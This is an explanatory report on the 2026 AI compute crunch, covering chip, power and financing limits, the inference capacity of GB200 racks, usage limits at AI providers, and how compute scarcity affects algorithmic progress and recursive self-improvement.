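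They can do so because chips at different sites can work on different parts of a batch. The sites only need to combine their results once per batch. The 2024 study worked out how much this slows training in a deliberately bad case, with data centres across the United States on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round, and combining the results takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run then has time for

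300 days ÷ 0.11 seconds ≈ 240 million batches

With batches of 60 million tokens, that is enough for about 6 × 10³¹ operations, 300 times as many as in the run it described as feasible.

The amount of data is a bigger problem than the distance. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, each site has to exchange the equivalent of two full copies of the model at 8 bits per number. One of the best network switches of 2024 would take

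2 × 16 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ (51.2 × 10¹²) = 5 seconds

per batch and would limit the run to about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. With 8 to 32 switches on each link, and faster ones by 2030, the limit rises to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹. The extra fibre is cheap compared with the chips.

Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres. Newer methods should make this easier. In reinforcement learning, a developer uses much of its compute to have the model attempt problems, and separate sites can do that with little communication between them. Multi-site training is harder to secure, because the developer has to protect the model's weights in more places. Splitting the work also doesn't add electricity to the grid. A company that trains at five 2-gigawatt sites doesn't need 10 gigawatts in one place, but it can't use those sites for other work at the same time.

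### Will chips, power or money run short first?

Epoch AI put power first and chips second in 2024, although it also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because more companies supply it. TSMC and Dylan Patel put chips first. You, Edelman and Ho think that the amount of money investors will commit matters more in the long run. (Since Epoch AI produced most of the estimates used on all sides, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.)

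Each view predicts something different about chips and their prices.

| Scarcest input | What you would expect to see | What late 2026 shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Powered halls wait for chips, and older chips rent for more | Rents for older chips rose 30–50% in one quarter, and TSMC can't meet demand |
| Power | Chips wait in storage, and owners of full sites scrap working ones | Delays at particular sites, but six-year-old chips still find customers |
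| Money | Chip makers have unsold stock even though chips rent for high prices | CoreWeave's bonds yield over 16%, but suppliers sell nearly all they make |

This evidence is most consistent with chips being the main limit in 2026. The age of the chips in use is stronger evidence than high rents. If electricity were the main limit, owners would be replacing Ampere chips, a 2020 design, with Blackwells, and few people would still be renting Amperes. High rents alone don't identify the limit, because a shortage of either chips or powered data centres would make chips that are already running more valuable.

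The time between a chip's sale and its first use is the clearest test of whether power or chip supply is the limit. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of them were running, and if it takes two, about 12 million were. Nobody publishes the true figure, but satellite images and companies' accounts allow rough estimates. If the delay grows to two or three quarters while chip makers still sell everything they make, power has become the limit. If it stays at one quarter and chip rental prices keep rising, chip supply is still the limit.

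Money will probably become the limit, perhaps around 2028, when the fabs and lithography machines now on order start producing and developers have much less room to grow faster than the industry. If chips then went unsold, the cause could be either a lack of money or weak demand. Falling rents would mean that customers did not want more compute. If rents stayed high while builders could borrow only at rates like CoreWeave's, money would be the limit.

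## How many users the installed chips can serve

OpenAI has around a billion users, and at the end of 2025 it had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute that year to serve customers and the other half for research and training. That is over 1,100 users for each H100-equivalent. At the same rate, about 7 million H100-equivalents would serve everyone on Earth, and more than that were already running. (The user count is more recent than the compute figure, so the true ratio was probably lower.)

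Most of these people probably ask a few short questions a day. An agent that reads thousands of lines of code before making a change needs far more compute.

### Reading the input and writing the answer

A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store intermediate results for every token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time and reads the cache for each new token.

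Calculation speed usually limits prefill, because the chips fetch the model's weights from memory once and use them on thousands of input tokens. During decoding, the chips fetch the weights again for every token of the answer and do little arithmetic with them each time, so memory speed is usually the limit. Operators therefore answer many users in one batch. Tom's Hardware explains that a GPU produces the most tokens per second when it serves many clients at once.

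### Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. It runs on a rack of 72 GB200s, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, and each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. At 4 bits per weight the model takes up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can move 576 terabytes a second, so fetching the weights once takes

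500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 fetches, plus one for prefill. Together these take 869 milliseconds, however many users share them. Reading each user's cache adds about 0.5 milliseconds over the whole answer. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user, 1 for prefill and 0.5 for decoding.

An operator can overlap the two kinds of work by starting the prefill for one batch while the chips are still decoding another. A batch of *B* users then takes as long as the slower of the two:

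time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

| Users in the batch | Time for the batch (milliseconds) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1,069 | 374,000 | 940 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,738 | 2,607 | 667,000 | 380 |

Up to about 870 users, the chips have spare arithmetic capacity while they wait for memory, so an extra user slows the others only slightly. Beyond that point, the arithmetic takes longer than the memory transfers, so any speed an extra user gets is taken from the others.

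The threshold is lower for longer inputs:

threshold = 869 ÷ (arithmetic time per user − memory time per user)

At 8,000 input tokens the difference is 1 millisecond. For 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI puts the threshold at 130 users, which implies a difference of about 6.7 milliseconds. The difference grows because the chips process three times as many tokens, and because Kimi compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes about ten times as much work. Fewer users can therefore keep the chips busy, and the rack produces fewer tokens in total.

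Other models may handle long inputs better. In September 2026 Epoch AI measured how long users wait for the first token of an answer. The wait grew with the square of the input length for GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

### From one rack to the world

Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs from a SemiAnalysis database. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design. The calculation matched them best when it assumed 65% of the rated computing speed and 30% of the rated memory speed, plus a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Epoch AI also assumed speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. That raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

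With all this included, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 output tokens per second. Nvidia had sold enough GB200s for 27,000 racks by the end of 2025, and enough of the newer GB300s for another 21,000. The first two columns of the table give Epoch AI's results for all of them. The third divides by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch AI considers acceptable. The fourth assumes that each person uses a million output tokens a day, about what Epoch AI infers for the average Meta employee.

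| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Answers in progress at once | People at a million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 1.7 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 520 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 43 million |

The calculation assumes that all 3.4 million chips sit in 72-chip racks, run day and night and serve only Kimi. In practice, research takes up many of the chips, and demand peaks during working hours. Epoch AI also guesses that Kimi is considerably smaller than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model of spring 2026, so the same chips would serve fewer users of that model. On the other hand, GB200s and GB300s made up only about 40% of the world's AI compute.

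The estimate for the longest requests is probably too low for agents, because it treats each request as new. An agent sends nearly the same history with every step, so the operator can keep the cache and skip most of the prefill. Epoch AI assumed that 80% of the input was already cached when it converted software budgets into tokens, but it did not make this assumption when it estimated supply. SemiAnalysis points out, however, that caches from long conversations can fill the HBM, and operators then have to move caches to slower memory.

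Artificial Analysis tests this kind of traffic by replaying real programming sessions and counting how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. Wccftech reports a result of 57.5 agents per GB300, which for 1.5 million chips would come to

1.5 million × 57.5 ≈ 86 million agents at once

That is between Epoch AI's figures for medium and long requests, although it covers only the GB300s and may involve a model of a different size from Kimi.

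### Is demand growing faster than supply?

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the number of tokens that the world's chips could produce with a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year. Memory speed was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but calculation speed, which was growing more slowly, limits the total in the long run. Epoch AI's November figure of 4.6-fold for agents also counts memory and the links between chips, so it rises faster when buyers switch to chips that are better at this work. In an extreme example from the agent benchmark, a GB300 ran 41 times as many agents as an H200, a 2024 chip, though its peak speed is only a few times higher.

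To estimate demand, Epoch AI used the number of tokens Google processes and the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all providers, which was around 5 billion tokens per second. Both figures had grown about tenfold in a year. If eight-ninths of the 5 billion were input tokens, providers were producing about 560 million output tokens per second, and the Blackwell chips could have produced 36 times as many when serving short requests. But that surplus would last only a little over three years if demand grew tenfold a year and supply grew 3.4-fold.

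Programmers could use up the capacity for long requests much sooner. Epoch AI estimated that about 14 million programmers used AI every day. If they all used it as heavily as employees at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times the supply for requests of 128,000 tokens.

More recent figures from Google show slower growth. Its customers sent 7 billion tokens a minute directly to its models in October 2025 (Google, 2025). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports nearly 32 billion a year later. That is 4.6-fold growth, which happens to match Epoch AI's estimate for agent capacity. Growth over the last three months was 40%, which would give only 3.8-fold growth over a year if it continued. These figures leave out Google's own products, such as search summaries, so they don't contradict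 the tenfold estimate.

Token counts are a weak measure of demand in any case. The comparison with supply needs the number of tokens that customers would buy if prices and model quality stayed the same, and neither does. Someone who switches to a model that needs a tenth of the compute per token, and then uses it five times as much, raises the token count fivefold but uses half the compute. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives a real example from the market for large models. Paid use rose 79% in a month while the average price fell 39%, so spending rose by only

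1.79 × 0.61 ≈ 1.09

or about 9%, close to the 8% it reports. Part of the lower average price may come from customers moving to cheaper models. A token count alone would suggest that demand nearly doubled in a month.

### Usage limits and higher chip rents

In late March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude hit their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes. Anthropic had made sessions use up their allowance faster at peak times, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI was also shutting down its video generator Sora while its programming tool Codex grew to four million developers a week. Closing Sora freed chips, though Sora may also have had other problems.

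Lennart Heim, a compute researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that flat subscriptions lead to usage limits because a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs roughly ten times as much to serve but still pays $20 a month. Companies could raise the price instead, but Heim thinks that for now they prefer limits because limits give everybody some access.

The limits in March probably reflected a shortage at Anthropic more than a worldwide one. Rental prices for most of Nvidia's chips fell in the first quarter, with the H100 and B200 dropping to about 23% below their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report. Epoch AI found that the leading developers used less than half of the world's AI compute, so one of them can run short while other companies have chips to rent out.

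Rents began to recover in April and May. By October the H200 cost 160% more to rent than in January, the B200 120% more and the H100 35% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The Russian report uses the same data but gives 143%, 111% and 54%. The discrepancy may come from confusing the rise since January with a comparison against normal depreciation. The data don't show whether rents rose because of demand from agents, late chip deliveries or a lack of powered sites.

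Rents were still high in late November, when the B200's implied price was $9.52 an hour, or about $3.80 per H100-equivalent (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Different measures of rental prices can vary a lot, however. In October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions but was advertised at $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

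OpenAI's limits are harder to interpret. The blog post *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that in late August OpenAI brought back a five-hour cap it had removed earlier in the summer. Around the start of December it gave ChatGPT and Codex one shared allowance, which some customers could use up as much as 40% faster, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* An OpenAI employee called the old way of counting a "billing mistake". Errors can also look like rationing. ASCII.jp's *ChatGPTの利用枠が“異常な速さ”で減る？* describes a case in June that OpenAI blamed on limits it had wrongly applied to some accounts. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* reports that OpenAI also dropped a planned cut for its $200 subscribers and raised other allowances. It could hardly have done so if it had no chips to spare.

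### How much cheaper models help

If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, developers can close the gap by cutting the compute needed per token about 2.9-fold a year. At a fixed level of quality, they have cut it faster than that. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given performance level fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, though prices also reflect profit margins, so compute per token may have fallen less. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well on Epoch AI's capability index as GPT-5 did in August 2025, and GPT-5.5's output tokens cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6's.

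Better serving software can let the same chips serve more users without a change of model. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* reports that changing the number format cut the cost of running Kimi on a B200 by a factor of 2.45 to 2.74. Operators can also send easy questions to small models, as ChatGPT's automatic mode does, since, as Heim points out, not every question needs the best model.

But when a better model comes out, customers switch to it for longer and harder work, which uses up much of the saving. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026 with limited capacity, but developers still used it far more heavily than Gemini 3, according to Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was adding capacity to keep up.

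By late 2026 the shortage seems to affect mainly agents and the newest models. Programming and long reasoning count towards ChatGPT's new shared allowance, but quick "Instant" conversations don't. In May, Epoch AI predicted roughly this outcome, with everyday users moving to smaller models and the largest models going to customers who would pay more.

### Customers and researchers need the same chips

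Estimates of how AI companies divide their chips between customers and research vary. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its chips roughly equally between the two in 2025, with a smaller share for research than in 2024. Other Epoch AI work has put inference's share at 60–80%, while Heim cites reports that about 60% goes to research and development. The companies rarely publish these figures, and the split changes as they gain customers.

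Serving customers and training models compete for chips more at some times of day than others. Customers mostly use AI when they are awake, while training can run all night, so a developer with enough chips for its busiest hour can let researchers use some of them at other times. Anthropic has encouraged customers to use Claude outside peak hours, which lets it serve more of them with the same number of chips.

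Serving customers also pays for future research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer moves 100,000 chips from research to customers for a year, and each earns $25,000 after running costs. The developer makes $2.5 billion, enough to buy 50,000 more chips if each costs $50,000, including its share of a site. Researchers give up 100,000 chip-years now and get 250,000 later if the new chips last five years. This works only if suppliers have chips to sell and customers don't leave for a rival's better model in the meantime. In a shortage like that of 2026, the developer may have to wait a year or more for the chips.

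Researchers now use agents themselves, which blurs the line between serving and research. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so OpenAI may soon have to ration use by its own staff as well as by its subscribers.

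## How computing supply affects the growth of AI capability

A developer that can't get more chips can still improve its models by finding training methods that need less compute. Researchers combine both sources of improvement in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves the compute needed, efficiency doubles, and the developer gains as much as it would from twice as many chips.

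Suppose a developer's physical compute grows fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. If a shortage cuts physical compute growth to twofold a year, how much effective compute growth slows depends on whether efficiency still improves threefold a year.

| | Growth of effective compute per year | Slowdown on a log scale | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
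| No shortage | 4 × 3 = 12-fold | None | 2.8 |
| Only physical compute slows | 2 × 3 = 6-fold | 28% | 3.9 |
| Efficiency slows too | 2 × √3 ≈ 3.5-fold | 50% | 5.6 |

The third row halves the logarithmic growth rates of both compute and efficiency. The log scale matters because each doubling of effective compute has so far brought roughly the same gain in capability. The shortage delays a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute by about a year if efficiency gains don't depend on compute, and by nearly three years if they do. Chip sales almost certainly can't keep growing at their present rate until 2030, so it matters a lot which assumption is closer to the truth.

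### How fast training methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, including this one, that range from 2.8-fold to fourfold a year. Other estimates are well outside that range. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gives 1.6-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate of tenfold from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold.

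These estimates partly measure different things. Gundlach holds the data and model size fixed, so he leaves out gains from improving either. Ho and colleagues cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The tenfold figure covers the whole development process. MIRI measures how quickly the most efficient developers match a level of capability that others have already reached. These developers can copy published methods and train on the leaders' outputs, so MIRI's rate is a poor guide to how fast the leaders improve.

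The next table again cuts the growth of physical compute from fourfold to twofold.

| Efficiency growth per year | Slowdown if efficiency is independent of compute | Slowdown if efficiency slows in step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 37% | 50% |
| 3-fold | 28% | 50% |
| 10-fold | 19% | 50% |

Fast algorithmic progress therefore protects a developer from a chip shortage only if that progress doesn't itself depend on chips.

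### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models and removed one improvement at a time to find out which inventions produced the gains of 2012 to 2023. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. Combined, the improvements produced a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

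They then compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain in efficiency from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data added another 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale.

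Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale make up most of it:

ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

A researcher who had stayed at 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount of compute by 2023 standards, might have gained only about 20-fold in a decade. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore be a few old inventions becoming more valuable as developers added compute.

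The rate of progress depends on the model used as the starting point. As compute grows, a modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its advantage over a simpler Transformer stays at about twofold.

The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs about a million times larger than the smallest runs in the fit. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in scaling is wrong by 25%. But Ho and colleagues had tested for such changes in their historical data and judged them negligible. The experiments also leave out better data and everything since 2023, including reinforcement learning, an important source of recent gains.

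The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for and find different methods. In that case, the historical record would overstate how much a shortage slows progress, although nobody has observed the leading developers working with a fixed supply of compute.

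### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to discover new methods. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which produce released models, and that the rest went to experiments and other preparatory work. After the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares, Denain and Wu (2026) found the same pattern at both companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Developers use the rest of their R&D compute to test ideas at several sizes, generate synthetic data and train models they never release.

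MiniMax and Z.ai could in principle skip many experiments by copying the leaders. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that both companies still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying seems to save less than you might expect. Even so, halving the compute for experiments might not halve progress, because research managers would presumably cancel the least promising experiments first.

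### The forecast for time horizons

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out what would happen if efficiency slowed in step with compute. They measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. In METR's data, mainly from software tasks, the horizon at 50% success doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

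The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective training compute, which is algorithmic efficiency *A* times training compute *C*:

Y = F(A × C)

In the second, efficiency improves through experiments:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *E* is the compute for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *E* grows steadily, efficiency settles at a log growth rate λ/β times that of *E*. If training and experimental compute also grow together, then

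log growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × log growth of compute

where *s* is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *s* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, fourfold growth in compute doubles the time horizon every 7 months, which matches the past trend. Twofold growth doubles it every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate the company's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025. To convert dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used. Compute and time horizon both follow nearly straight lines on a log scale, and the forecast uses the ratio of their slopes.

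A test of whether *s* stays constant compared small and large versions of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. Most of the models' time horizons were inferred from other tests rather than measured directly.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumes that compute per dollar improves at its past rate. It projects that compute will stay close to the old trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly.

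| Task length | Success rate | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | About 2 years |
| One month | 50% | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14 in 2028, a milestone that is then two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one that is six doublings away arrives 42 months late. Delays are also longer if returns to compute diminish, for which the Llama and Qwen results are weak evidence. With diminishing returns, the one-week task milestone arrives 7 years late instead of 2.

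The weakest assumption is that compute for experiments is the only thing that improves algorithms. The historical data can't confirm it, because compute, staff and time horizons all grew steadily in the same years. A model in which algorithms improve by a fixed percentage every year would fit those trends equally well but predict a much smaller delay. The Llama and Qwen test doesn't settle this either, because it checks only how capability responds to training compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assume that AI researchers could not speed up progress without more compute.

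The compute projection is also out of date. The Information's headline put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion, while later reports put its planned spending at about $750 billion through 2030. The two totals may not cover the same things, but the newer plan would probably delay the slowdown or make it milder.

### What the 2026 measurements show

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. In May, it added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have been about 7 hours by March. Later estimates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months.

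Growth in compute doesn't seem to explain a doubling every four months, which would require compute to grow roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If each dollar also buys 49% more compute every year, the formula gives a doubling time of about 6 months for OpenAI and 5 for Anthropic. Something else, perhaps better reinforcement learning or help from AI in research, seems to have improved models faster than the formula predicts.

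That conclusion rests on a few months of data, and the newest models are near the limit of what the test can measure. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20%. It is also too early to test the main prediction against these measurements, because the forecast slowdown in compute doesn't begin until about 2028.

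### Could AI researchers replace scarce compute?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend towards AI that designs its own successor, but only "given enough compute". Economists study this condition with a constant-elasticity production function:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*K* is compute for research, *L* is research labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies use about σ% more compute per researcher.

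The table holds compute fixed and gives compute and labour equal weight. Extra researchers can raise output without limit if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, is 1 or more, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1, when compute and labour are complements.

| Elasticity σ | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
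| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 270 times | No limit |

With only ten times the labour, the elasticity makes fairly little difference. It matters enormously if a developer can run millions of AI researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's compute per employee with the price of compute relative to wages and got an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour could easily replace compute. When they counted near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs, instead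 of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace these experiments at all.

An invented example shows how the same facts can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, and a company responds by using six times as much of it per researcher. The elasticity is then

ln 6 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 2.58

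Now suppose its largest training run also became six times bigger. Each near-frontier experiment then costs three times as much relative to wages (6 × ½), but each researcher can still run only as many as before, so the elasticity is zero.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and, lacking better data, assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of possible near-frontier experiments constant, so it partly determines the second result. It is also hard to reconcile with You's estimate that experiments and other preparation took about nine times as much compute as final runs, though the two figures may rely on different definitions of training. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the first estimate if the true ratio were constant, but it may well have changed between 2014 and 2024.

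### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that scarce compute probably wouldn't stop AI from rapidly improving AI, at least early on. Sceptics often borrow elasticities from other industries, such as American manufacturing, where the figure is about 0.7. Applied to AI research, that figure would cap progress at about six times its present speed, however many brilliant AI researchers were added. Davidson finds any cap below ten times implausible, because those researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the software.

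He also doubts that the manufacturing figures apply. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. The figures measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, because companies reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful.

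Davidson also argues that researchers need compute only as a means to run experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips.

The strongest argument that limited compute will slow algorithmic progress is that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs show what will work in the next big model. Better algorithms don't let a developer run more of these experiments, because the largest training run uses the better algorithms too. Davidson answers that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that for ten years training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so near-frontier experiments have become scarcer, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

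Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken both answers. In a small experiment, the Transformer looked only about 8 times better than the LSTM, with little sign that its advantage would reach the hundreds at larger scale. And if most of the measured progress came from using old inventions at larger scale, progress could have stayed steady even while researchers found fewer new ones. Davidson's argument is stronger for work that researchers can test with little compute, such as making existing software run faster, than for the search for a new design.

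He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. He prefers elasticities between 0.83 and 1. Even at 0.83, a thousandfold increase in research labour speeds up progress tenfold, so progress could be very fast for a few years even with a firm ceiling.

### How strong the feedback is now

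In September 2026 Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors estimated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more chips or staff. They multiply the strengths of three links:

(efficiency gained from research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

They set the first link at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. The product of the links therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

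To see how close AI is to that, they took a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when its effect was close to zero, so each point added about

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 9%

That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point.

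The threshold depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort grows threefold, the first link rises from 1 to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% would already exceed. If efficiency grows only 1.6-fold, the threshold is about 36%. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

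More direct evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. METR tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding more.

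Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to linear, because adding agents and compute also adds repetition and waste. Tasks that only people can do are another possible limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these tasks but deliberately leaves out compute shortages, so its results describe what AI labour could do if chips were not scarce.

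The time needed to train and test each new AI model also limits how quickly improvements in AI can lead to further improvements. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), if each improvement leads to one 1.5 times as large in the next AI model, and each new AI model takes six months, the size of the improvements can grow at most 2.25-fold a year (1.5 × 1.5), however fast the research is. Developers with more chips could shorten this cycle, so compute affects the speed of the feedback even where it doesn't determine whether progress accelerates.

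### How AI increases its own supply

More capable AI can also lead to more compute, most clearly through revenue. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic moved to secure more compute as demand for its models grew rapidly. Over half of Anthropic's revenue already goes on compute, so extra sales can pay for much more of it. Investors strengthen the effect by paying for chips before the sales arrive.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, progress accelerates if the combined strength of this revenue loop and the research loop exceeds 1. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the best models have gained perhaps 10 to 15 points a year on the index, or 7–11% more revenue per point. Each 2.7-fold increase in compute adds 6.5 points, so the revenue loop has a strength of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The research loop has a strength of about 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5). The sum is slightly above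 1, which would mean that progress can already sustain its own acceleration.

This rough calculation probably overstates the effect. It attributes all revenue growth to better models, although some comes from marketing and from customers who are only now adopting older ones. It also assumes that a company can spend extra money on chips at the same price. One developer can get more chips by outbidding others, but when the whole industry tries to buy more during a shortage, much of the money goes into higher prices until new fabs open.

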